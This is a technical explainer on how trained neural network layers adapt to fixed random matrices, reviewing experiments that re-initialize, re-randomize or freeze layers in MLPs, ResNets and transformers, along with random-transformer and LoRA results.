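The two-dimensional swap generalizes to random rotations. Let R and R′ be independent random rotations in 1,024 dimensions, and suppose V has learned to restore the input from Rx, so V = Rᵀ. If R′ replaces R, the network computes RᵀR′x. The product RᵀR′ is itself a random rotation, so the output has the same length as x but points in a random direction. Its cosine with x has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√1024, or about 0.03. The average squared error is 2‖x‖², twice the error of always outputting zero, as in the two-dimensional network.

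Replacing only part of R does correspondingly less damage. If the new matrix is aR + bR′, with a² + b² = 1, the network computes ax + bRᵀR′x, and the cosine with the original signal is about a. Replacing 10% of R's variance in this way changes every entry but leaves a cosine of about 0.95.

Retraining V repairs a complete swap, but only if V has enough trainable weights. In *Element-wise Modulation of Random Matrices for Efficient Neural Layers*, Szorc (2025) built an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, from fixed random matrices. Each layer could learn only a scale for every input and output, plus an offset. When the decoder's matrices were independent of the encoder's, training collapsed, which Szorc attributes to geometric misalignment. Training was stable when the decoder used the transposes of the encoder's matrices, which gave it the copy of R that it would otherwise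 have had to learn by gradient descent. This network had 6,960 trainable parameters and reproduced handwritten digits with an average squared error of 0.0165, against 0.0034 for an ordinary autoencoder with 1.3 million.

### How R becomes informative about the data

A fixed R is independent of the training data D, so by itself it carries no information about D, and I(R; D) = 0. V depends on both R and D, so once V is known, R and D are generally no longer independent, and I(R; D | V) > 0.

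In the two-dimensional network, V alone gives the right stretching factors but not the input directions they apply to, because every possible rotation R would imply a different pair of directions. If R is also known, the directions can be calculated from T = VR. Similarly, a random encryption key is independent of the message, but the key and the encrypted text together are enough to recover the message completely.

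*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) reports an analogous experiment in which every layer was trained. An attacker who knew the final weights and all but one of the training images tried to reconstruct the missing image. The attacker trained many similar networks, each with a different image in the missing place, and then trained another network to predict that image from the weights. When the attacker also knew the random starting weights, the average squared error was 0.0089 for handwritten digits and 0.0049 for small colour photographs. Without them, it was 0.0695 and 0.0931, worse than choosing the closest image the attacker already had (0.0232 and 0.0291). The starting weights contained no information about the missing image, but this attack needed them to extract that information from the trained weights. A stronger attack might not need them.

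Because R and D are independent, a fixed R has the same distribution whatever the task. Comparing its singular values with the Marchenko-Pastur law therefore cannot show whether V has adapted to R.

### Nonlinear layers and a moving R

With a nonlinearity φ between the layers, V receives h = φ(Rx), and the gradient becomes

∇L(V) = V E[hhᵀ] − T E[xhᵀ]

Rᵀ is no longer a factor of every update, but R still determines both averages, E[xhᵀ] and E[hhᵀ]. For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU, E[xhᵀ] = ½SRᵀ, so the first update from V = 0 still has Rᵀ as a factor and is half the size of the linear one. Later updates also involve E[hhᵀ], which depends on the lengths of R's rows and the angles between them when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The outputs of the nonlinearity can span all m dimensions, so training can also change parts of V that would stay fixed in a linear network.

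The formula for V* also fails. A ReLU maps a number u to u/2 + |u|/2, and a reader with a linear target needs the first term but has to cancel the second. In a random layer, V can cancel it only approximately, by combining many outputs. But the nonlinearity also lets V approximate nonlinear targets, which no V could do in the linear case. Sous and Winer repeated their experiments with a frozen random ReLU layer and found that the trained readout still improved with more outputs or training examples. When the inputs were sparse, extra examples helped less, as in the linear case.

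A ReLU also lets a later layer that has not adapted to R estimate the length of the input. A linear random layer's outputs average about zero, but a ReLU's outputs are never negative, and their average is proportional to the input's length. Averaging 4,096 of them gives this length with a typical error of about 2%, whichever random matrix is used. Replacing R would hardly affect a network that needed only the length, but it would scramble the information about the input's direction.

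Training usually changes R too, so V has to keep adjusting to it. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version that, at every step, sets the readout to its best values under a penalty on large weights. The two differ mainly early in training, when a readout that starts at zero still has to learn a useful map from the features to the targets. After that, they stay close. The fixed-R solution can then approximate V for the current R, but V now influences R as well. In the linear network, the gradient for R is Vᵀ(VR − T)S, so every update adds combinations of V's rows to the columns of R.

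## Do trained networks depend on the particular random matrix they started with?

Some trained networks depend on the particular random matrix they started with. In small image classifiers, most layers can be reset to their values from before training and the network still works, but with fresh random values from the same distribution, its accuracy falls to chance. This difference mostly disappears in blocks that a residual connection bypasses. In the language model Pythia-1B, the original random values work no better than fresh ones.

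### Original random values and fresh ones

Zhang and colleagues changed one layer of a trained network at a time and measured accuracy on test images without retraining. They either restored the layer's values saved at the start of that training run (re-initialization) or drew new values from the same distribution (re-randomization).

The simplest network tested classified MNIST handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy. It had three ReLU layers of 256 units and a linear output layer. Re-randomizing any of the four layers reduced accuracy to chance. Re-initializing the first layer, which returns it to its starting values, was also very damaging, but re-initializing any other layer hardly affected accuracy.

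This contrast is the central evidence that a network can depend on a particular random matrix. Let R be a layer's random starting matrix and Δ everything that training added to it. Re-initialization removes Δ and keeps R, while re-randomization replaces both with a new random matrix R′. A network that did not need the layer, or needed only some random projection of the right size, would still work after either change, and a network that needed Δ would fail after both. The upper layers of the MNIST network worked with R but not with R′, although both matrices come from the same distribution and neither contains anything learned from the data. The only systematic difference is that R was in place while the other layers trained, so those layers must have adapted to it.

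*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the test on 100 MNIST networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. Before any change, the networks averaged 96.8% accuracy.

| Layer | Accuracy after re-initialization | Accuracy after re-randomization | Predictions that re-initialization left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 9.9% | 57% |
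| 2 | 90.5% | 10.1% | 92% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 10.3% | 96% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 9.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 9.8% | 96% |
| 6 (output) | 89.9% | 10.0% | 91% |

Re-initializing either the second layer or the output layer lowered accuracy by between 6 and 7 percentage points. Even in the middle layers, re-initialization raised the average loss by about 0.3. Most of that rise doesn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on which digit gets the highest score, not on how far ahead that digit is. So Δ contributes something in every layer, but it matters far less than the difference between R and R′.

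Mason-Williams and colleagues also tried an intermediate change, giving each weight a fresh random magnitude but the sign of its original starting value. Accuracy was higher than after ordinary re-randomization. They suggest that the signs mark out the subnetworks described by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network already contains smaller subnetworks that could be trained alone to full accuracy. A simpler explanation is that copying the signs keeps the new matrix close to the original matrix, R. They drew weights from a uniform distribution centred on zero, which gives the two matrices a correlation of 0.75. A matrix that close to R should work fairly well with layers adapted to R, whether or not signs play any special role. Testing a blend of R and a fresh matrix with the same correlation to R would show whether the signs have any further effect.

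Width and task difficulty affect how much of a trained network can be reset to its starting values. In the MNIST experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the layers above the first tolerated resetting better as the network became wider. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. They conclude that a large network on an easy task learns mainly in a few layers, while the others act as random projections followed by nonlinearities. On MNIST, the distance a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer tolerated resetting, and the relationship was weak in the residual networks they tested.

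Their training setup may have made this result more likely. By default, they left out batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, because both promote changes in the weights or signals. The patterns remained when they added these techniques, but the default networks were less accurate than usual. Their 152-layer residual network had an error rate of 31.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 22.6% when they used both techniques.

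### Could the wrong signal strength explain the failure?

A fresh matrix might break the network for a reason other than a mismatch with R. It might produce signals that are too strong or too weak, or activate too many units at once, so that later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

A change in overall signal strength is unlikely to cause the damage from re-randomization, because R and R′ come from the same distribution. In a wide layer, their outputs should have similar lengths and similar numbers of active units, unless an earlier layer has adapted to R. If signal strength were the cause, re-initialization should therefore do as much damage as re-randomization, but it does less.

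Shifts in the average activity of individual units are harder to rule out as a cause of the damage. The inputs to an upper layer have passed through a ReLU, so their average is not zero, and each unit responds to that average differently. Re-randomization therefore changes which units are usually active. Offsets in the next layer may have adjusted to the old averages, so part of the damage could come from shifted averages instead of scrambled signals. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often units in the changed layer were active when the original units were inactive, or the reverse. More frequent mismatches were associated with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.78), but both kinds of damage would produce such a correlation.

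Two tests could separate the effect of shifted averages from the effect of signals reaching the wrong weights. The first is to rescale and shift each unit after the swap until its mean and variance match the old values. If accuracy stayed at chance, shifted averages could not be the main cause. The second is to shuffle the rows of R, together with their offsets, so that the layer outputs the same numbers for every input but in a different order. Applying the same shuffle to the next layer's columns would repair the network completely, without training. If the entries of R are independent and random, the shuffled matrix is exactly as likely a draw as the original. Any damage from the shuffle alone could therefore come only from signals reaching the wrong weights.

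### Re-initializing several layers at once

Layers that can be re-initialized individually without much harm cannot always be re-initialized together. When Zhang and colleagues re-initialized every layer above the first in an MNIST network with five hidden layers, the network failed. It did much better when they re-initialized every other layer, about half of the total. The network therefore needs at least some of the learned changes in its upper layers, though it can usually manage without those in any one layer.

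The single-layer results also leave it unclear which layers adapted to R. In the table above, the network lost only 1.9 points when the third layer was reset to its starting values. If only the third layer's learned changes had fitted the second layer's matrix, losing them should have been as bad as re-randomizing the second layer. Layers further up may also have adapted to that matrix. The first layer, whose re-initialization did the most damage, may also have learned to produce signals that the random matrices above it already map to the right digits.

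### Residual blocks often survive both changes

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in residual networks for image classification (ResNets). The blocks that survived re-initialization also survived re-randomization, but the final linear layer, which has no bypass, survived only re-initialization.

The skip (or residual) connection explains why, since replacing a block changes only what that block adds to its input. Suppose the input has length 1 and the block adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.2. If a re-randomized block instead adds an unrelated vector of the same length, the cosine between the new sum and the original is about 0.96. In a plain chain of layers without skip connections, the cosine could be close to zero.

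This can protect a network even when several blocks change at once. In a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 with four stages of four blocks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights of one randomly chosen block in each stage with fresh random values. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

The protection has limits. The first block of each stage usually changes the size of the signal, so its skip connection cannot pass the input through unchanged, and these blocks were often sensitive. More blocks were sensitive on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, especially in smaller networks such as the 18-layer ResNet18. Mason-Williams and colleagues found worse damage in ResNet34. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.3% to an average of 36.4% when they re-randomized the second convolution in a block, and to 2.5% when they re-randomized the first.

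Signal strength may be a problem in that case. The standard ResNet34 uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel with averages stored during training. Those averages describe the old convolution's outputs and may be badly wrong for a new one. Recomputing them on ordinary images before measuring accuracy would remove this problem.

If a network still works after a block is re-randomized, that is no evidence that the network uses the block's particular starting values. The block's output may be too small to matter, or the rest of the network may tolerate the noise.

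### Frozen random blocks compared with removed blocks

A network can also train while some of its blocks stay random. Zhang and colleagues trained only the first convolution, the first residual block of each stage and the final classifier, and froze the other blocks at their random starting values. They also trained networks with the frozen blocks removed. The networks had no batch normalization, so the frozen blocks had no trainable scales that could adjust their outputs.

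| Network | Frozen or removed blocks | ImageNet error, fully trained | One block re-initialized after training (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet101 | 29 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152 | 46 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

The error after removal is the same in each row because the three networks differ only in the blocks that were removed. In ResNet152, the 46 frozen random blocks lowered the error by almost 6 points compared with removal, so the trained parts clearly used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on ImageNet the random projections and their nonlinearities are needed to maintain accuracy. That fits the two deeper networks, but in ResNet50 the 12 frozen blocks raised the error by almost 3 points. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this reversal or report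 variation between runs for freezing or removal.

On CIFAR-10, frozen random blocks made almost no difference in the deeper networks. ResNet152 had an error of 9.17% with frozen blocks and 9.23% without them, compared with 8.54% when fully trained. ResNet50 again did worse with frozen blocks, with an error of 11.74%.

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet152 provide a second kind of evidence for adaptation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network and then re-initialized a group of blocks, the network performed badly. When they instead kept the same blocks at random values throughout training, the error was only 0.6 points above normal. The blocks held random values in both cases, but only in the second had the rest of the network trained with them that way.

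### Retraining only the layers that read the matrix

None of these tests shows directly that R′ could have replaced R if the layers that read it had been retrained. The decisive control would replace R with R′, keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the layers that read R′. If accuracy returned, R′ must have carried the necessary information all along, and the network must have failed because those layers were still adapted to R. Zhang and colleagues did no retraining after changing a layer, and neither did Mason-Williams and colleagues in their re-randomization tests.

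The closest experiments are older. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on half of ImageNet's classes, reaching 62.5% accuracy. They then froze its first few layers, reset the later layers to new random values and retrained those later layers on the same images.

With one or two frozen layers, the network recovered its full accuracy. With three to six, it recovered only part of it, and the drop was largest at four and five. With seven, when only the output layer was retrained, accuracy was almost back to normal. The frozen layers still supplied everything that the original upper layers had received, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation between neighbouring layers, which had reached a solution together that the upper layers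 could not find again when trained alone. The drop disappeared when they let the lower layers train too.

Gradient descent finds the least-squares solution for a single linear reader, but with several nonlinear layers it can fail to find a good solution even if one exists. The decisive control, retraining the readers on R′, therefore also requires retraining the same readers on the original matrix R. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a failure of training for a defect in R′.

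Yosinski and colleagues also swapped layers between networks, but the layers were trained. They froze the lower layers of a network trained on one half of the classes and trained new upper layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. At layers three to five, accuracy dropped, but most of the drop also occurred when the network kept its own lower layers, so the swap added little. New upper layers can therefore adapt to lower layers from a different training run, at least where both runs have learned useful features. Each network took about nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs for each layer.

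When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers at random values, accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers and was close to chance with three or more. With three, even the loss on the training images did not fall. This suggests a problem with training and does not show that the random layers had destroyed the information. Yosinski and colleagues caution that other settings might work much better. Earlier work on smaller networks and a smaller dataset had found random filters almost as good as trained ones, and He and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from deeper random networks.

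These networks also show how training can erase a starting matrix. Yosinski and colleagues used weight decay of 0.0005 with momentum of 0.9, which carries each step's effect into later steps and makes the decay about ten times stronger. Their learning rate began at 0.01 and fell tenfold every 100,000 steps. Over the 450,000 steps of training, decay would leave only about 0.4% of R in the final matrix unless the gradient restored it. The co-adaptation they found is therefore mostly between learned values, and is weak evidence about whether later layers adapt to a random matrix that training has left almost unchanged.

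### Re-initializing and re-randomizing transformers

Most of these experiments used small, older image networks. The 2022 journal version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to transformers and again found that only some layers tolerate re-initialization. The Pythia models allow a direct comparison of starting and trained weights at a larger scale, because their developers published both.

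Mason-Williams and colleagues changed one matrix at a time in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They measured how often it predicted the next token correctly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also re-randomized matrices in two GPT-2 models, which they tested the same way, and in a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies ImageNet photographs. They could not re-initialize matrices in these three models because the starting weights were not available. The table gives accuracy averaged over each model's layers.

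| Changed matrix | Pythia-1B, re-initialized | Pythia-1B, re-randomized | GPT-2, re-randomized | GPT-2 Large, re-randomized | ViT, re-randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 43.9% | 79.1% |
| Query, key and value | 42.2% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 43.6% | 77.8% |
| Attention output | 42.7% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 43.0% | 77.5% |
| First MLP matrix | 33.3% | 32.2% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 52.8% |
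| Second MLP matrix | 41.1% | 41.0% | 35.4% | 42.4% | 71.8% |

The attention matrices select information from other positions in the input and combine it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices form a two-layer network inside each transformer layer. All these matrices are inside residual blocks, and most replacements did modest damage on average. Parts outside the blocks were much more sensitive. Re-randomizing GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, reduced its accuracy to 7.3%. Re-randomizing the ViT's input or output layer reduced the ViT's accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

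In Pythia-1B, the original values had an advantage of 0.1 to 1.1 points over fresh ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a meaningful difference, but the standard errors of the averages range from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Much of that uncertainty probably comes from differences between layers, so comparing the two changes within each layer might reveal a small effect. The advantage is still far smaller than the 85-point gap in the MNIST networks.

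The Pythia result does not prove that the starting values are irrelevant, because both replacements remove Δ. Replacing the first MLP matrix with either R or R′ lowered accuracy by about 15 points. That could happen even if the second MLP matrix had adapted to R, because it may also depend on the first one's Δ. A better test would keep Δ and replace only R, giving R′ + Δ. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the network still uses R together with Δ. Researchers could run this test on Pythia with the published weights.

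Two other studies re-initialize parts of transformers without making this comparison. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) describes a test that gradually moves a component from its trained values towards its starting values and records how far it can go before performance falls by a set amount. The paper treats returning to the starting values as a milder form of setting the component to zero, because random starting values average zero. That would be misleading for the MNIST networks, because setting a whole layer to zero would make the output the same for every image, while restoring the original random values preserves most of the accuracy.

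*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) examines vision transformers in which some layers started with pretrained weights and others with random ones. After fine-tuning on medical images, it resets one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning. The layers most sensitive to this reset were often at the boundary between the pretrained and random parts. We would expect the two parts to need the most adjustment to each other there, but the test does not separate dependence on the starting values from dependence on what the layers learned during fine-tuning.

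### Training transformers around frozen random parts

Freezing asks a different question from re-initialization, namely whether the rest of a transformer can learn to work with random matrices that stay fixed. In attention, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K determine how strongly the token at one position attends to the token at another. If the vectors at the two positions are x and y, the score is

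(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) freezes the query and key matrices (Q and K), which determine how much each token attends to the others, at random values and trains the rest of the transformer. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as ordinary transformers. They also formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. However, as retrieval tasks became harder, their performance declined sooner than that of ordinary transformers.

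Softmax has no weights, so it cannot adapt to a particular Q and K. The trained parts of the model have to produce vectors x and y that give useful scores with the fixed matrices, or make use of the resulting attention pattern. Good performance after training therefore shows that the network can work with random matrices, but measuring how much it depends on the particular matrices it was trained with would require replacing Q and K after training.

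Freezing whole transformer layers leaves much less room for adaptation. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen random layers with six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model. On a task based on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, the training loss with the random layers stayed at chance for 50,000 steps. On copying and addition, the random layers allowed some learning but did worse than the pretrained ones. Both results held for two independent random draws. They are evidence that a transformer's architecture is not enough by itself. They don't rule out random layers in general, since other researchers have solved some algorithmic tasks by training only the embeddings around a random transformer.

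## Must the adaptation happen in the later layers?

The layers before a random matrix R can also adapt to it, and in some transformers this works better than adapting the later layers. The claim that R carries information only when the later layers are adapted to it is therefore too narrow.

In the two-dimensional network, replacing R (a rotation by 50 degrees) with R′ (a rotation by 140 degrees) broke the network, and a new reader repaired it. We could instead keep the old reader V and put a matrix U in front of R′ that turns every input 90 degrees clockwise. U maps (1, 0) to (0, −1), and R′ maps that to (0.64, 0.77), the same output R gave for (1, 0). V then gives the correct answer, (3, 0). V still doesn't fit R′, but U, R′ and V together compute the right function.

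Gradient descent can find U in much the same way as it finds V. If R and V are fixed and only U trains, the gradient of the average squared error is

∇L(U) = (VR)ᵀ(VRU − T)S

where T is the target matrix and S the covariance of the inputs, as before. When V was the trainable matrix, Rᵀ was the last factor of every update. Here (VR)ᵀ is the first factor, so R's values build up in the layer before R.

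Whether the earlier or later layers should adapt depends on whether the random matrix R mainly limits the information that reaches the later layers or the outputs the network can produce. A later layer cannot restore anything that R discards. An earlier layer can change what R receives, but the network's output will still lie in the range of VR.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all of a transformer's interior weights at their random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings (a vector for each input symbol), the position embeddings and the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible output). Their main networks, with two layers and a width of 1,024, had about 25 million frozen weights and between 90,000 and 627,000 trained ones, depending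 on the task.

The networks had to solve four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a specified marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written with their digits reversed.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

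The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts. The LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network, trained in full.

| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | LSTM, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
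| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

At width 1,024, the random transformers solved every task. They even balanced parentheses better than the fully trained transformer, though Zhong and Andreas suspect that the fully trained model did worse because of poor training settings.

These networks could adapt both before and after the random interior. To separate the two effects, Zhong and Andreas also trained only some of the outer parts and left the others random.

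| Task | Only the embeddings trained | Only the unembedding trained | Token embeddings and unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (training pairs) | 68.3% | 47.9% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition (test pairs) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 17.7% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 27.3% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

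Training only the embeddings was enough for perfect accuracy on three of the four tasks, even though everything after them was random. Training only the unembedding did not come close to perfect accuracy on any task. The fourth task, modular addition, needed both to be trained. With only one trained, the networks memorized many of the training pairs but did little better on new pairs than chance, which is about 0.5%.

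Residual connections cannot explain why training only the embeddings succeeds. They let a token's vector bypass the random matrices, but only at its own position. To find the value that belongs to a marker, the network has to move information between positions, and only the random attention matrices can do that.

The random query and key matrices are almost useless at first for picking out a particular token. With the starting values that Zhong and Andreas used, the attention scores between unadapted vectors have a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so each position takes close to a plain average of the tokens before it. But two vectors chosen to fit the matrices can have a score of about 50 in an attention head of 64 dimensions, which is more than enough to single out one token. Training the embeddings can produce such vectors, but training the unembedding can't, because it is applied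 after the averaging.

A baseline in the same paper supports this explanation. Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a running sum of the tokens and got 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition, almost the same as when they trained only the unembedding.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* compares the model with frozen query and key matrices to one that mixes positions with the same random matrix for every input. Earlier layers can change the attention in the first model by changing the vectors that the random matrices compare, but they cannot change the mixing in the second. The second model matched ordinary transformers on many tasks but fell short on language modelling and on tasks that require induction heads, where the right position to attend to depends on the input.

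### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A wide random network transforms vectors differently in different parts of its input space. Training the embeddings places the inputs in a small subspace where the random interior already performs the computation required for the task, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

To test this, they measured how much of the variation in the network's internal vectors lay along the ten directions in which the vectors varied most. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, ten directions would hold about 1% of it. For modular addition, the top ten held 73% after the embedding, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. The ten most variable individual neurons held only about 3%, so the embeddings had not simply confined the variation to a few neurons.

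This measurement is only moderate evidence, because fully trained networks also concentrate their activity. On the needle task, the top ten directions held 84% of the variation after the first layer of a fully trained network, compared with 30% in a random one. In a more direct test, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and unembedding of a random transformer to reproduce the outputs of other, small random transformers. This worked for narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. Random interiors therefore seem able to supply only computations that fit in a few dimensions. The four tasks meet this condition. Modular addition, for example, needs at most six dimensions in a two-layer transformer.

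It is less clear how much of the algorithm the random interior supplies. Each embedding is a fixed vector for one symbol, so the interior has to combine two embeddings to add two numbers. But for modular addition, training arranged the number embeddings in circles. This arrangement is a large part of the solution because it turns addition into adding angles.

Zhong and Andreas succeeded with ten different random interiors for each task, so no special draw was necessary. They did not replace an interior after training the embeddings around it. We would expect the replacement to break the network, because there is no reason to think the subspace that suits one draw would suit another.

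### Random interiors store little information

At a width of 16, few subspaces are available to the embeddings. Random transformers of that width scored 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained ones scored 97.2%. The needle task was hard for both, so that comparison mostly reflects the lack of width.

Zhong and Andreas found a different limit when they tested memorization. They assigned a random value from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so the network had no rule to learn. They then trained two-layer transformers of width 128 until accuracy stopped improving.

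| Transformer | Pairs memorized | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.54% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random interior | 4.53% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

The random transformer had 40% as many trainable parameters but stored less than 6% as much information, so having fewer trainable parameters explains only part of the difference. Each pair of numbers needs its own answer, but the embeddings contain a vector for each number and none for each pair. The random transformer's interior is frozen, so it cannot store associations between numbers as a trained interior can.

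Language modelling requires both memorized facts and general rules. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters had a loss of 2.64. A fully trained transformer of width 32 did about as well with 0.7 million parameters, and the best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. Adding more random layers did not help.

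### Steering a random transformer with its prompt

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even the embeddings can stay random if the prompt fits the network. They use a soft prompt, a list of vectors placed before the input, which don't have to correspond to words. Their network has one attention layer with one head, and every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution.

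The proof makes attention imitate a standard way of estimating a function f from examples. Given n inputs xᵢ with known values yᵢ, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts the value at a new input x by averaging the known values, with more weight on nearby examples:

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Softmax attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so the two match if each example has a prompt vector pᵢ with the right attention score and the right value. The score has to be

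x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² + β

for every x, and the output that the network reads from pᵢ has to be yᵢ. The term in ‖x‖² is missing because it cancels in the average. The constant β is there because the new input also attends to itself, and raising all the prompt scores by β makes that unwanted contribution negligible.

With the network's weights fixed, these requirements are linear equations in pᵢ. There are only two more equations than x has entries, while pᵢ has as many unknowns as the network is wide. We can write them as Gpᵢ = tᵢ, where G comes from the random weights and tᵢ from the example. Gaussian weights make the rows of G linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution always exists, and the shortest one is

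pᵢ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹tᵢ

The least-squares reader T(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ comes after the random matrix R and inverts it. A prompt comes before the random weights and inverts them in the same way. The prompt is computed from those weights, just as the reader is computed from R, so a prompt computed for one network would generally be useless for another.

The theorem assumes that f does not change too abruptly (Hölder continuity), that the inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, and that the examples are drawn evenly from it with bounded noise. If the slope of f is bounded, the average squared error falls roughly as n to the power −2/(2 + d). Halving the error takes about 4 times as many prompt vectors on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. No method can do much better with noisy examples of such general functions.

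All of the network's information about f is in the prompt. The random layer only compares the new input with the stored examples. The construction uses one prompt vector per example, and the bound on the vectors' length grows with n, so the theorem does not show that prompting a random network is efficient. Hsu and Lai leave open whether fewer vectors would be enough.

The theorem also does not show that training would find the prompt, because the construction calculates it from full knowledge of the weights. In experiments on a sphere, the calculated prompts matched the Nadaraya-Watson estimator almost exactly. Gradient descent found prompts that worked well when only the attention weights were random, but it found nothing useful when the embedding and readout were random too. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the very large attention scores that result from giving all the weights a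 variance of 1. Their proof does not cover feedforward layers, residual connections, multiple heads, depth, or prompts made of ordinary words.

### Scaling the rows and columns of a random matrix

Adaptation can also happen in the same layer as the random matrix, immediately before and after it. Szorc's layers do this with trainable scales, which multiply the matrix's entry in row i and column j by wᵢaⱼ, where wᵢ is the output scale and aⱼ the input scale. A matrix with 784 inputs and 512 outputs has 401,408 random entries but only 1,296 scales, so most of its structure stays as it was randomly drawn.

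Scales cannot repair the swap in the two-dimensional network, because they would have to turn R′ into R. Scaling a matrix's rows and columns never changes the product of its two diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two, and this ratio is −1.42 for R′ and −0.70 for R. This helps explain why Szorc's autoencoder collapsed when its encoder and decoder used independent random matrices.

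Scales and offsets can achieve more in classification, which does not require one exact map. A three-layer network with 3,108 trainable parameters classified 91.7% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network with 535,818. For small colour photographs, Szorc used random layers only in the last part of a convolutional network and trained the earlier layers normally. That network classified 87.4% correctly, compared with 86.2% for a network without random layers. The earlier layers could learn features that suited the random matrices after them, which may be why accuracy did not fall. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate this effect, and the network without random layers may have done worse because it overfitted.

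### Adapters with one random factor

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by adding a small correction to a pretrained weight matrix. The correction is a product BA, where A compresses the layer's input to r numbers and B expands them to the size of the output. Typically r is between 1 and 64, while the layer has thousands of inputs and outputs. The adaptation happens after the random matrix if we freeze A at random values and train B, and before it if we freeze B at random values and train A.

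Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, derive the best trainable factor in each case for a single linear layer. Let D be the ideal change to the pretrained matrix and S the covariance of the inputs. If the frozen factor has perpendicular directions of length 1, the solutions are

B* = DSAᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹ when A is frozen

A* = BᵀD when B is frozen

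The first is the least-squares reader again, with A in place of R and D in place of T. In both cases, the trained factor contains the random factor's entries.

Zhu and colleagues prove that freezing A is almost always at least as good as freezing B when the layer is much wider than r. A random B restricts the correction to r random output directions, whatever A is. With 1,024 outputs and r = 8, those directions contain on average 0.8% of the ideal change in the output. A random A loses just as much if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in all 1,024 directions. But real inputs are usually correlated, so much of what A discards can be predicted from the r numbers it keeps. If the inputs occupied only 8 dimensions, a random A would lose nothing.

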